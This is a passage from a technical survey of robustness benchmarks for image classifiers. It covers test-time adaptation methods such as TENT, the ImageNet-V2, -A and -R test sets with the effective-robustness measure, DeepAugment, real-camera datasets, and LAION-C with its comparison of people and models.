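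Adaptation also stopped helping when models were trained on very large datasets. It lowered the mCE of a ResNeXt-101 trained on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7. When the same design was first trained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, adaptation barely changed its mCE, from 51.7 to 51.6, and it made a larger version worse, from 45.7 to 47.3.

A system could also use these statistics to estimate its own accuracy without labels, because the network tended to make more errors the further the statistics had moved from their stored values. Within a single corruption, the estimates were off by one or two percentage points. When Schneider and colleagues fitted them on a validation corruption and applied them to others in the same group, the estimates were off by 5 to 15 points, which is too much for most purposes.

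### Updating weights without labels

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, went further and trained part of the network during the test. Ordinary training needs labels to measure error. Their method, TENT, minimises the entropy of the network's predictions instead:

$$H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

With two classes, probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 have an entropy of 0.67, and probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 have an entropy of 0.33. The idea rests on an observation about corrupted images, that predictions with low entropy are right more often. TENT handles each batch as follows:

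1. Normalise the responses with the batch's own mean and variance, ignoring the stored values.
2. Classify the images and compute the average entropy of the predictions.
3. Adjust the learned scale and shift of every channel a little, in the direction that lowers the entropy.
4. Use the adjusted network for the next batch.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the network's parameters. Wang and colleagues did not change the rest because the parameters are the network's only record of its training. They used batches because a single image allows a useless solution, in which the network assigns all the probability to the class that is already most probable.

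On ImageNet-C, TENT had an error of 44.0%, averaged over all five severities. Replacing only the statistics gave 49.9%, and the best single robust training method in the comparison gave 50.2%.

However, entropy falls just as readily when a network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so TENT needs a network that is already right fairly often. A classifier trained on handwritten digits got 71.3% of photographed house numbers wrong, and TENT raised its error rate to 79.8%.

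Entropy minimisation also makes a network's probabilities less trustworthy. *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (Nam, Kim and colleagues, 2025) ran TENT on CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise and found that the calibration error, the gap between how confident the network is and how often it is right, tripled over the run. This matters for flagging unusual images by their low maximum softmax probability, because TENT trains the network to raise that probability on every image. The paper did not test detection, and a detector could still work if the images kept the same order when ranked by that probability.

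### What makes adaptation fail

The standard tests suit these methods because they use large batches, apply one corruption at a time and present the classes in random order. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, a July 2026 survey by Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, describes what happens when these conditions don't hold.

Small batches give poor estimates of the mean and variance. Replacing the statistics gives an error of 20.4% on CIFAR-10-C at the usual batch size of 200, but *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation* (2022) reports an error of 26.3% with a window of eight images. Batches that mix corruptions are also a problem, because a mean taken over both foggy and noisy images fits neither kind.

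Test-time adaptation works worst when images of the same class arrive together. Suppose a car is stuck behind a bus, and nearly every frame in a batch shows the bus. The batch's mean then mostly reflects the bus, and subtracting it removes much of the evidence that a bus is there. *Generalized Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Continuous Dynamic Scenarios* (2023) tests this on ImageNet-C with strongly clustered classes and changing corruptions. Replacing the statistics gave an error of 97.2%, and TENT gave 99.9%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. An unadapted ResNet-50 isn't affected by the order of the images, and gets about 82% wrong even at severity 5.

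Methods that update weights can also become less accurate over long runs, because each update builds on the last. *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation* (2022) introduced a test in which the network adapts to the 15 corruptions in sequence without being reset. TENT's error on CIFAR-10-C rose from 18.6% with a reset before each corruption to 20.7% without resets, slightly worse than replacing the statistics alone.

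The results on individual corruptions show why. The sequence starts with three kinds of noise, and what TENT learned from Gaussian noise helped with the next two. On impulse noise, its error was 28.6% without resets and 33.0% with them. After that, not resetting raised the error on 11 of the remaining 12 corruptions, with the largest increase on contrast, from 12.1% to 20.3%. Adapting to one corruption, much like training on one, evidently helps with similar corruptions and can hurt on others. Maharana and colleagues report that TENT's error can exceed 50% over ten rounds of the sequence, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted network.

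Later methods try to keep the network from drifting. EATA skips images whose predictions are too uncertain and penalises changes that would make the network forget its training. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026) examines whether this filter can leave so little to learn from that EATA does hardly more than replace the statistics. CoTTA, proposed with the continual test, learns from a slowly changing average of its own past versions and keeps restoring randomly chosen weights to their original values. Its error on CIFAR-10-C was 16.2%, but it can need up to 32 extra passes through the network. It did not help with clustered classes, where its error on ImageNet-C was 99.7%.

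Newer network designs also limit the approach. Vision transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which works within each image and stores no statistics from training, so there is nothing to replace. Maharana and colleagues expect this limitation to hold on any benchmark, but they are more cautious about how methods rank, since nearly all published results come from one fixed order of corruptions.

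### Reporting results at severity 5 only

Schneider and colleagues reported mCE over all five severities, so readers can compare their results with those from 2019. Most later work on adaptation reports the plain error at severity 5. Wang and colleagues did this in 2020 for the small CIFAR images, but not for ImageNet-C. By 2026 the practice was standard, and *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) reports severity 5 error for both the CIFAR images and ImageNet-C.

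The usual continual test also uses only 5,000 images per corruption. With 15 corruptions at one severity, the total is 75,000 images, or 2% of ImageNet-C. *Source-Free Controlled Adaptation of Teachers* adds a run on all 50,000 images per corruption, still at severity 5.

The table puts the different scores for a ResNet-50 side by side. The severity 5 figures are from the survey by Maharana and colleagues.

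| Method | mCE | Error, all severities | Error, severity 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 76.7 | 60.8% | 82.0% |
| Replacing the statistics | 62.2 | 49.3% | 65.2% |
| TENT | – | 44.0% | 62.5% |

The 65.2% covers only one severity, so it can't be compared with the mCE of 65.0 that Schneider and colleagues got with eight images. It can't be converted to an mCE either, because calculating an mCE requires the errors at the other four severities. Dividing by the published AlexNet errors doesn't help, since those are averages over all five.

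The best method in the survey's ImageNet-C table, from *Robust Mean Teacher for Continual and Gradual Test-Time Adaptation*, has an error of 54.8% at severity 5. But the survey's figures need some care. It lists TENT at 34.2% on CIFAR-100-C, whereas *Robust Mean Teacher* reports 60.9% for TENT without resets, and the survey says its own results also come from tests without resets. TENT beats the unadapted network, which the survey lists at 46.5%, only if the lower figure is right.

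Testing only at severity 5 takes a fifth of the computing time needed to test all five severities, and differences between methods should be easier to see there because corruption does the most harm. But a system in use will meet light fog more often than the thickest kind, and results at severity 5 can't show whether adaptation improves or reduces accuracy on images that the network already handled well.

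*SwordBench*, by contrast, leaves out severity 5 because it often hides the object. Unlike the adaptation papers, it tests methods for removing a concept, such as the presence of shot noise, from a model's internal representation of an image. The tests use ten ImageNet classes and noise at severity 4. The objection to severity 5 applies more strongly to the adaptation papers than to the 2019 benchmark, where severity 5 is only a fifth of the score.

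The adaptation results limit how many of the images can be unrecognisable. At severity 5, an adapted network with an error of 54.8% identifies the object in about 45% of the images, and with 1,000 classes very few of those answers can be lucky guesses. The unadapted network identified it in only 18%, so it got at least a quarter of the images wrong even though they contained enough information to identify the object. It is unknown how many of the other 55% also contain enough.

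## ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R: whether gains carry over to real images

The tests described so far use algorithms to degrade ImageNet photographs. In use, a classifier also receives images that differ in ways no algorithm produced, such as a photograph taken from an odd angle or a cartoon in place of a photograph. Two research groups asked whether methods that help on ImageNet-C also help with such images, and came to opposite conclusions. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Rohan Taori and five colleagues found little benefit. Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) replied in *The Many Faces of Robustness* that the gains do carry over.

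### Four test sets of unaltered images

Both groups used test sets that keep ImageNet's classes and change the images. Relative to the ImageNet training set, these are all covariate shifts.

| Test set | Images | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Sketches | 1,000 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 200 |
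| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, tattoos, sculptures and other renditions | 200 |

Of the three datasets, ImageNet-V2 differs least from ImageNet, yet a wide range of networks score 11 to 14 percentage points lower on it than on ImageNet. Part of that drop may come from statistical bias in how its makers selected the photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that correcting for this bias would shrink the drop to 3.6 points. People do about equally well on both sets of photographs.

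Hendrycks and colleagues made ImageNet-R because ImageNet's annotators were told to leave out paintings and drawings. They searched Flickr for phrases such as "lighthouse cartoon", paid online workers to pick out the correct images, and had graduate students check the result. They also added line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, so similar results on the two datasets are partly due to shared images.

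### How selection distorts ImageNet-A scores

Suppose two networks each misclassify 250 of 1,000 photographs and share 150 of those mistakes. If a test consists only of the first network's mistakes, that network scores 0%. The second gets 100 of the 250 right and scores 40%, although the two are equally accurate on the full 1,000. Selecting the second network's mistakes instead would reverse the scores.

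ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that networks less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet photographs score close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each extra point of ordinary accuracy brings at least eight points on ImageNet-A. This abrupt change at ResNet-50's accuracy results from how the photographs were selected, and it doesn't appear on the other test sets.

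Researchers usually compare training methods on a ResNet-50, the network for which ImageNet-A is least informative. In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified 2.2% of the images correctly, and the best of their augmentation methods raised this to 3.9%. A larger network, ResNeXt-101, reached 10.2% with ordinary training. These scores are weak evidence of whether augmentation helps with difficult photographs in general.

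(ImageNet-A has a companion called ImageNet-O, which shows new classes and is meant for testing detectors.)

### Effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 models, including 78 with standard ImageNet training, 86 with a method for improving robustness and 30 with much more training data. Their 213 test conditions included ImageNet-C's corruptions, adversarial attacks and seven natural shifts. The natural shifts included ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A, several sets of video frames, and ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in varied scenes.

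A high score on shifted images, like a low mCE, may reflect nothing more than general accuracy. Instead of subtracting the clean error, as relative mCE does, Taori and colleagues ask how well standard models of the same clean accuracy do on the shifted images. They first convert each accuracy $a$ to

$$\operatorname{logit}(a) = \ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

This scale stretches the two ends, so going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. They then fit a straight line through the standard models:

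$$\operatorname{logit}(\beta(x)) = k\,\operatorname{logit}(x) + b$$

Here $x$ is a model's clean accuracy and $\beta(x)$ is the accuracy on shifted images that the line predicts for it. Effective robustness is the surplus over the prediction:

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{clean}}(f)\big)$$

In an invented example, let $k = 1$ and $b = -0.6$. A network with 76% clean accuracy has a logit of 1.15. Subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.55, which converts back to a predicted accuracy of 63.5%. If the network classifies 66% of the shifted images correctly, its effective robustness is 2.5 points. For a second network with 88% clean accuracy, the predicted accuracy is 80.1%. If its accuracy on the shifted images is 78%, its effective robustness is −2.1 points, even though it is more accurate than the first network on both kinds of image.

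The real figures are smaller. EfficientNet-L2, one of the most accurate models in the study, had 88.3% clean accuracy. The line predicted that its accuracy would drop by 8.6 points on ImageNet-V2, but it dropped by 7.5, so its effective robustness was 1.1 points.

A method can also score well on this measure by lowering clean accuracy a lot and shifted accuracy a little, which leaves the network worse but above the line. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network without the method. For example, on a test that scores each video by its worst frame, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50s among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate than an ordinary ResNet-50.

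### How well corruption scores predicted natural robustness

For the standard models, clean accuracy predicted accuracy on ImageNet-V2 almost perfectly, and nearly all the other models were within about two points of the line relating the two. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes was the furthest above the line, by 2.1 points. More training data did not always help, since a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was 0.2 points below the line.

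Taori and colleagues then compared effective robustness on corrupted images with effective robustness on the natural test sets, leaving out the standard models. The correlation was only 0.24 for ImageNet-V2 and −0.01 for ObjectNet. They concluded that a good average score on synthetic corruptions does not imply robustness to natural shifts.

A low correlation is to be expected on ImageNet-V2, because effective robustness hardly varies there. If no method moves a model far from the line, corruption scores have little to predict. The result supports the practical conclusion that the methods didn't help on ImageNet-V2, but it is weaker evidence about natural shifts where models differ more.

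The correlations were higher on single video frames, at 0.61 and 0.52 for the two video sets. Blur corruptions were among the best predictors there, perhaps because many video frames are blurred. For ImageNet-R, the correlation was 0.76 among robustness methods other than adversarial training, but including adversarial training lowered it to 0.35.

Some single corruptions also predicted robustness on ImageNet-V2 better than the average did. For brightness, the correlation was 0.56 on the released ImageNet-C files and 0.34 on the version generated in memory. But a ResNet-50 trained on brightened images was 0.3 points below the line on ImageNet-V2, so a corruption that predicts natural robustness isn't necessarily useful for training.

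### DeepAugment and the reply

Hendrycks and colleagues were answering an early draft by Taori's group, which had results for ImageNet-V2 and one video set. To test whether augmentation could help with other natural shifts, they introduced a new method, DeepAugment, which distorts training images as follows:

1. Take a network that turns one image into another. They used two, one built for compressing images and one for enlarging them.
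2. Damage the network at random, for example by setting some weights to zero or reversing their sign, and disturb the signals between its layers.
3. Pass a training photograph through the damaged network and save the distorted output.

The classifier then trains on the original photographs and both sets of distorted copies, which have unusual colours and textures but usually still show the object. Hendrycks and colleagues state that these distortions are disjoint from ImageNet-C's, but the effects may overlap somewhat. When they used only the enlarging network, which was built to restore detail to small images, the Corruption Error fell most on pixelation, from 77 to 46.

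The table shows results for a ResNet-50. The first three columns of figures come from Taori and colleagues, and the last two from Hendrycks and colleagues. All are accuracies except effective robustness, which is in percentage points.

| Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-R | Real blurry photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 41.6% | −0.8 | 36.1% | 41.3% |
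| Ordinary and stylized images | 74.6% | 47.9% | 0.6 | 41.5% | 43.3% |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 50.8% | −0.5 | 41.1% | 45.6% |
| DeepAugment | 76.7% | 53.9% | 0.7 | 42.2% | 45.8% |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 75.8% | 58.3% | −0.1 | 46.8% | 48.3% |

DeepAugment with AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-R by nearly 11 points without improving clean accuracy, so a general improvement in accuracy can't explain the gain. Pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many labelled images, added only one point. All the networks still did badly on renditions, whereas an ordinary ResNet-50 correctly classifies 92% of photographs from the same 200 classes.

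The last column is a more direct test of ImageNet-C, because it compares simulated blur with real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues searched Flickr for class names plus the word "blurry" and collected 1,000 photographs from 100 classes. They tested ten models on these photographs and on ImageNet-C's four kinds of blur. The models ranked in nearly the same order on both, with a rank correlation of about 0.94 according to the published figures.

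The gains were smaller on real blur, however. DeepAugment with AugMix lowered the error by 20 points on simulated blur and by 7 on the real photographs. AugMix beat an ordinary ResNet-152 by four points on simulated blur but only tied with it on real blur. Hendrycks and colleagues called their results a "resounding validation" of synthetic benchmarks, which is too strong a claim for a test with no real noise, snow or fog.

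### How far the two papers conflict

The two groups largely agree on the measurements. In the final version of their paper, Taori and colleagues tested the DeepAugment models. Models trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 10 to 11 points on ImageNet-R, but DeepAugment gave none on ImageNet-V2 or ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues' statement that current methods offer "little to no improvement" on natural shifts therefore doesn't hold for ImageNet-R.

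Hendrycks and colleagues also found natural shifts on which augmentation failed. They trained networks to recognise types of shop from street photographs taken in North America. The error was 27% on new photographs from the same region and 57% on photographs from France. The error on the French photographs was 59% with DeepAugment and 55% with AugMix. On photographs of clothing, no method helped much more than its better ordinary accuracy would explain when there were changes in size, viewpoint or how much of the garment was hidden.

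Most of the disagreement comes from calling very different changes "natural". Renditions and blur alter textures and fine detail, as do ImageNet-C's corruptions and the augmentations that help against them. French shopfronts have different architecture, and ImageNet-V2's photographs differ from the originals in ways that are hard to see. An augmentation that distorts textures would not obviously help with either. Which features of an image have changed therefore seems to matter more than whether the image is synthetic or natural.

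The groups differ on what counts as robustness. Hendrycks and colleagues list larger models as a method that improves it, since a ResNet-152 makes fewer errors on ImageNet-R than a ResNet-50. Taori and colleagues count this as robustness only if the improvement exceeds what the larger model's higher clean accuracy predicts. The error itself matters to someone choosing a model, but a researcher studying a training method needs to know how much of the improvement came from higher clean accuracy.

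### Corruptions that use depth

Better simulation can make synthetic tests more realistic. ImageNet-C's fog formula ignores how far away each part of the scene is. ImageNet-3DCC, based on 2022 work by Kar and colleagues, uses estimates of scene depth, so fog can thicken with distance and blur can depend on where the camera is focused.

ImageNet-C and ImageNet-3DCC appear to rank models in much the same way. Yang and colleagues report mCE on both for eleven models, from the small MobileNetV2 to ConvNeXt-base, before applying their own method, Suppress and Diversify. The order is identical apart from one tie on ImageNet-C. Suppress and Diversify helped less on ImageNet-3DCC, where it lowered mCE by an average of 1.7 points on the ten models other than ConvNeXt-base, less than half its gain on ImageNet-C. Both benchmarks simulate their corruptions, so the agreement in rank doesn't show that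 either matches the output of a real camera.

### Images degraded by a real camera

For *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (2024), Baek, Park and colleagues photographed ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room. They took 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures, varying the room lights and the camera's sensitivity, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, contains real sensor noise and bad exposure, and the correct label of each picture is known. Its successor, ImageNet-ES-Diverse, uses printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) describes this setup as more realistic because a screen gives off its own light.

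Baek and colleagues found mixed results for augmentation on ImageNet-ES. When they fine-tuned a ResNet-50, adding DeepAugment and AugMix to simpler augmentations raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. However, a ResNet-50 that Hendrycks's group had released, trained with the same two methods, scored 61.4% on ImageNet-ES, compared with 50.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

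Neither comparison is conclusive. The fine-tuning used only 1,000 original images, very few for methods designed for all of ImageNet. Baek and colleagues list the released model as pretrained on ImageNet-21K, in which case augmentation may not explain all of its performance. Fine-tuning partly on real captures gave a clearer result, raising accuracy from 49.6% to 55.8% on ImageNet-ES and from 51.0% to 51.8% on ImageNet-C.

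Synthetic corruptions can also help predict which pictures a classifier will get wrong when they are photographed with a real camera. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, tested 44 classifiers on nine corruption types and on the screen and print photographs. For each classifier, they ranked the pictures it had classified correctly when clean by the average probability it gave the right class under corruption. Under mild camera conditions, the riskiest 20% of pictures contained 67% of the failures on screen photographs and 45% on prints. When they ranked the pictures by the classifier's confidence on the clean versions instead, the figures were 58% and 36%. In the harshest print conditions, the corruption ranking was hardly better than chance at separating failures from successes.

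This shows that corruptions can rank images by risk, but not that they can rank models. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared models directly, but in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and tested them on Cityscapes images with ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3, and on real street photographs taken at night or in fog, rain or snow.

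| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation across models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

The low figure for night is unsurprising, since the brightness corruption makes images lighter. The failure on fog is more serious because the fog corruption is meant to imitate real fog, yet the frost corruption predicted performance in real fog better. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy overall, but they did not control for performance on clean images. Some of the correlation of 0.76 may therefore arise only because better networks do better on both tests, which is the problem effective robustness was designed to address.

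They also report no rank correlations. Together with the results on real blur, their figures suggest that synthetic corruptions can separate strong models from weak ones but are a poor basis for choosing between similar models, especially for use in fog or at night. More realistic-looking corruptions may not be enough to fix this. *CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its artificial rain and snow to match measurements from real bad-weather photographs, but cautions that this does not test whether robustness rankings carry over to real weather.

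## LAION-C: whether ImageNet-C is still out-of-distribution

When Hendrycks and Dietterich published ImageNet-C, networks trained on ImageNet had usually not been trained on the corruptions in the test. Many current models are trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images that nobody has checked individually, often from LAION, a family of public datasets of captioned web images. Li, Klein and colleagues argued in *LAION-C* (2025) that ImageNet-C is no longer out-of-distribution for these models, and they built a new test with stranger distortions.

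### The argument from exposure

Their argument runs as follows:

1. A corruption tests generalisation only if it was absent from training.
2. Web-scale datasets already contain blurred, noisy and compressed images.
3. A high ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect exposure to these corruptions, and not an ability to cope with new ones.

The 2019 rule against training on the test corruptions is based on the same principle. A developer who trains on web data can break that rule without knowing it.

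However, a corruption can be rare in training data without being entirely absent, and the argument includes no threshold for how much exposure stops it from being out-of-distribution. Mintun and colleagues' experiment with mixed training corruptions suggests that a little may be enough.

The conclusion is only that exposure may explain the scores. A direct test would be to remove the corrupted images from a web dataset, train a model on the rest and measure how far its ImageNet-C score falls. Li and colleagues didn't run this test, but another study did something similar for paintings and drawings.

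### What happened when researchers removed the drawings

CLIP, a model that matches images with text, does much better than earlier networks on ImageNet-R and other collections of artistic renditions. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, asked how much of this improvement comes from renditions in the training data. They started from LAION-200M, a version of LAION-400M without near-duplicates. They labelled 19,000 of its images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, then trained classifiers to sort the rest.

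With thresholds strict enough for 98% precision, the classifiers identified 7.9% of LAION-200M (about 16 million images) and 0.4% of ImageNet as renditions. These are low estimates, because the strict thresholds leave most images unclassified. The default thresholds gave 13.9% for LAION-200M and 1.2% for ImageNet.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues next trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier marked as natural. This model did noticeably worse on renditions, and they concluded that training on renditions accounts for a significant part of CLIP's usual performance.

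A 2023 study led by Mayilvahanan had looked more favourable to CLIP. It removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still generalised well. But at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the model had still seen many drawings. Removing close matches evidently isn't enough to make a test set out-of-distribution if many other images in the same style remain.

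This makes the exposure argument more plausible for ImageNet-C but doesn't prove it. A model might learn a lot about sketches from other sketches, but much less about noise from the occasional noisy photograph.

### Six artificial distortions

Li and colleagues assumed that web datasets probably contain every realistic corruption, so they chose artificial ones. The table shows the weakest and strongest of the five levels.

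| Distortion | What it does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with part of another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions | 20 regions |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent vertical strokes | 224 columns | 60 columns |
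| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with squares, circles and stars | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches of other photographs | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of the squares in a 14 × 14 grid | By 50 | By 150 to 255 |

(The paper describes the mosaic setting both as a tile size and as the number of tiles along each side. Accuracy falls as the number rises, which makes sense only for tile size.)

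The images come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues merged 285 of its narrow classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat, bottle and tool, because people can't reliably sort pictures into hundreds of categories. Each broad class has 273 photographs. Applying six distortions at five levels to every photograph gives 131,040 test images, enough for a three-point difference between two models to be statistically significant. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 6.25%.

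### Whether LAION-C is further from LAION

Li and colleagues offer three kinds of evidence that their distortions are less familiar to web-trained models than those in ImageNet-C. They first searched LAION for the names of the ImageNet-C corruptions and related terms, and easily found similar-looking images for all four groups of corruptions. The search doesn't measure how common such images are, or whether they are as badly degraded as images at severity 5. Some of the new distortions probably exist online too. The code for the glitch effect, for instance, is based on a public program for making glitched pictures.

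They also measured the distance between datasets with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). A neural network, here a version of CLIP, turns every image into a list of numbers. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the averages of these lists for two datasets, and $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ describe how the numbers vary together, then

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

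The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C. LAION-C is less like LAION as a whole than ImageNet-C is, but the argument depends on whether LAION contains some similar images. If 1% of LAION-400M were blurred, a model could learn from four million blurred images, yet they would barely change the dataset's average. The distance to the nearest examples, which Mintun and colleagues used for ImageNet-C̄, would be a better measure.

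The last comparison is of how difficult the two datasets are. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 broad classes as LAION-C, the stronger models all had similarly high accuracy, but their accuracy on LAION-C was lower and varied widely. Li and colleagues take LAION-C's greater difficulty as a sign of greater novelty.

But a distortion can also be difficult because it obscures the object. At the strongest level, the geometric shapes cover 93% of the object on average and the stickers 92%. Li and colleagues also chose distortions that models found challenging, and set the strongest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer could do no better than guess. Because they selected for difficulty, it isn't independent evidence that the distortions are novel. Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by first matching the difficulty of their candidate test sets to that of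 ImageNet-C.

A fine-tuning experiment helps show whether models struggle with LAION-C because its distortions are unfamiliar or because they destroy the information needed to classify the images. If the information were gone, fine-tuning could not help much. Li and colleagues took a large vision transformer pretrained on two billion LAION images and fine-tuned it on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with the LAION-C distortions. Accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. At the strongest level of vertical lines, it rose from 19.4% to 90.0%.

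So most of the model's errors on vertical lines came from unfamiliarity, but that isn't true of every distortion. At the strongest level, accuracy after fine-tuning was 47.7% on mosaics and only 14.3% on stickers. The paper's tables give conflicting figures for accuracy on stickers and geometric shapes before fine-tuning, so the size of the gain on those two is uncertain.

The experiment shows only that a model can recover the labels from the images, and Li and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model relies on cues that people wouldn't use. They report no equivalent experiment for ImageNet-C, which would have helped test whether web-trained models already handle blur and noise well. If they do, further training on blurred and noisy images should improve them very little.

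### How people compared with models

Hendrycks and Dietterich called classifiers "subhuman" in 2019 without testing any people. Li and colleagues tested 19 students in a darkened laboratory, with 11,400 trials in total. Participants saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. They could earn small bonuses for high accuracy, and they practiced on images with different distortions from those in the test.

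Li and colleagues also tested 58 vision models, along with the multimodal models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table gives accuracies averaged over the five levels. EVA-G, a large vision transformer, had the highest overall score. The ResNet-50 was trained only on ImageNet.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G | GPT-4o | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% | 42.8% | 28.0% |
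| Vertical lines | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% | 45.4% | 18.8% |
| Glitched | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% | 65.1% | 20.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% | 80.1% | 23.4% |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% | 54.2% | 21.2% |
| Stickers | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% | 36.5% | 7.0% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% | 54.1% | 19.9% |

The "best person" is a composite, because each participant saw only two of the six distortions. The overall figure of 55.2% is the average of the best results on each distortion, which makes it a demanding standard for the models.

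EVA-G exceeded the best human score by 12 points overall, but only because of the checkerboard, shapes and stickers. It scored below the best person on mosaics, vertical lines and glitched images. A related model, EVA-02, did slightly better than the best person on vertical lines (58.2%) and almost as well on glitched images (78.2%). Li and colleagues' summary that the best models match or outperform the best people is fair overall, except on mosaics.

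The large lead on covered images needs careful interpretation because Li and colleagues think the models probably use whatever background remains visible. With only 16 possible answers, some visible water makes "boat" or "fish" a good guess even if the object is completely hidden. They also suggest that some models benefit from masked image modelling, which trains a network to predict hidden parts of images. If so, covered images are not entirely new to those models, which weakens the claim that LAION-C tests them on something absent from training.

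Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 50.2%, somewhat below GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to current multimodal models.

### Whether people and models make the same mistakes

Li and colleagues also measured error consistency, which is how often a model and a person succeed or fail on the same images, beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, then

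$$\kappa = \frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Suppose a person and a model are each right on 60% of images. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be right on 36% of the images and both wrong on 16%, so $p_e$ is 52%. If they are in fact both right or both wrong on 66% of the images, $\kappa$ is 0.14/0.48, or about 0.29. A value of 1 would mean they failed on exactly the same images.

The paper gives the range for its models as 0 to 0.4 in one place and 0.15 to 0.45 in another. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become as accurate as people without becoming more human-like. The low agreement between models and people supports this, but only one person saw each image, so the study can't show how well two people agree. Two people may also fail on quite different images when a distortion is strong enough to force them to guess.

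### Artificial distortions and real use

Cameras don't produce distortions like LAION-C's mosaics of other photographs, so it's unclear how well a LAION-C score predicts a deployed system's performance. Li and colleagues present the test as a stand-in for unforeseen problems. This assumes that a model that performs well on one strange distortion will tend to perform well on others.

Their results give this assumption mixed support. They compared 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C and found a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66 between ImageNet-C and LAION-C. About 83% of model pairs would therefore rank in the same order on both tests. But performance can differ greatly between distortions that seem alike. BEiT-v2-L, another vision transformer, scored 43.8% on stickers and 11.8% on geometric shapes, although both distortions cover the object with clutter.

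Prior exposure to corrupted images isn't necessarily a problem for someone choosing a model. If a system will have to handle blurred images, it makes sense to use a model that has learned from them. Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness in terms of accuracy on corrupted images, regardless of how the model acquired it. Exposure matters when a researcher treats the score as evidence of how a model will handle something new.

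Familiar corruptions can still reveal weaknesses in web-trained models. Wei and colleagues used synthetic corruptions to predict classifiers' failures on screen and print photographs, and included models trained on captioned images. Under mild camera conditions, the predictions had an AUROC of 85% for screens and 80% for prints. When they gave each picture the score of another picture from the same class, the AUROC fell to 55% and 58%, so the predictions had relied on information about the individual pictures, not only their class.

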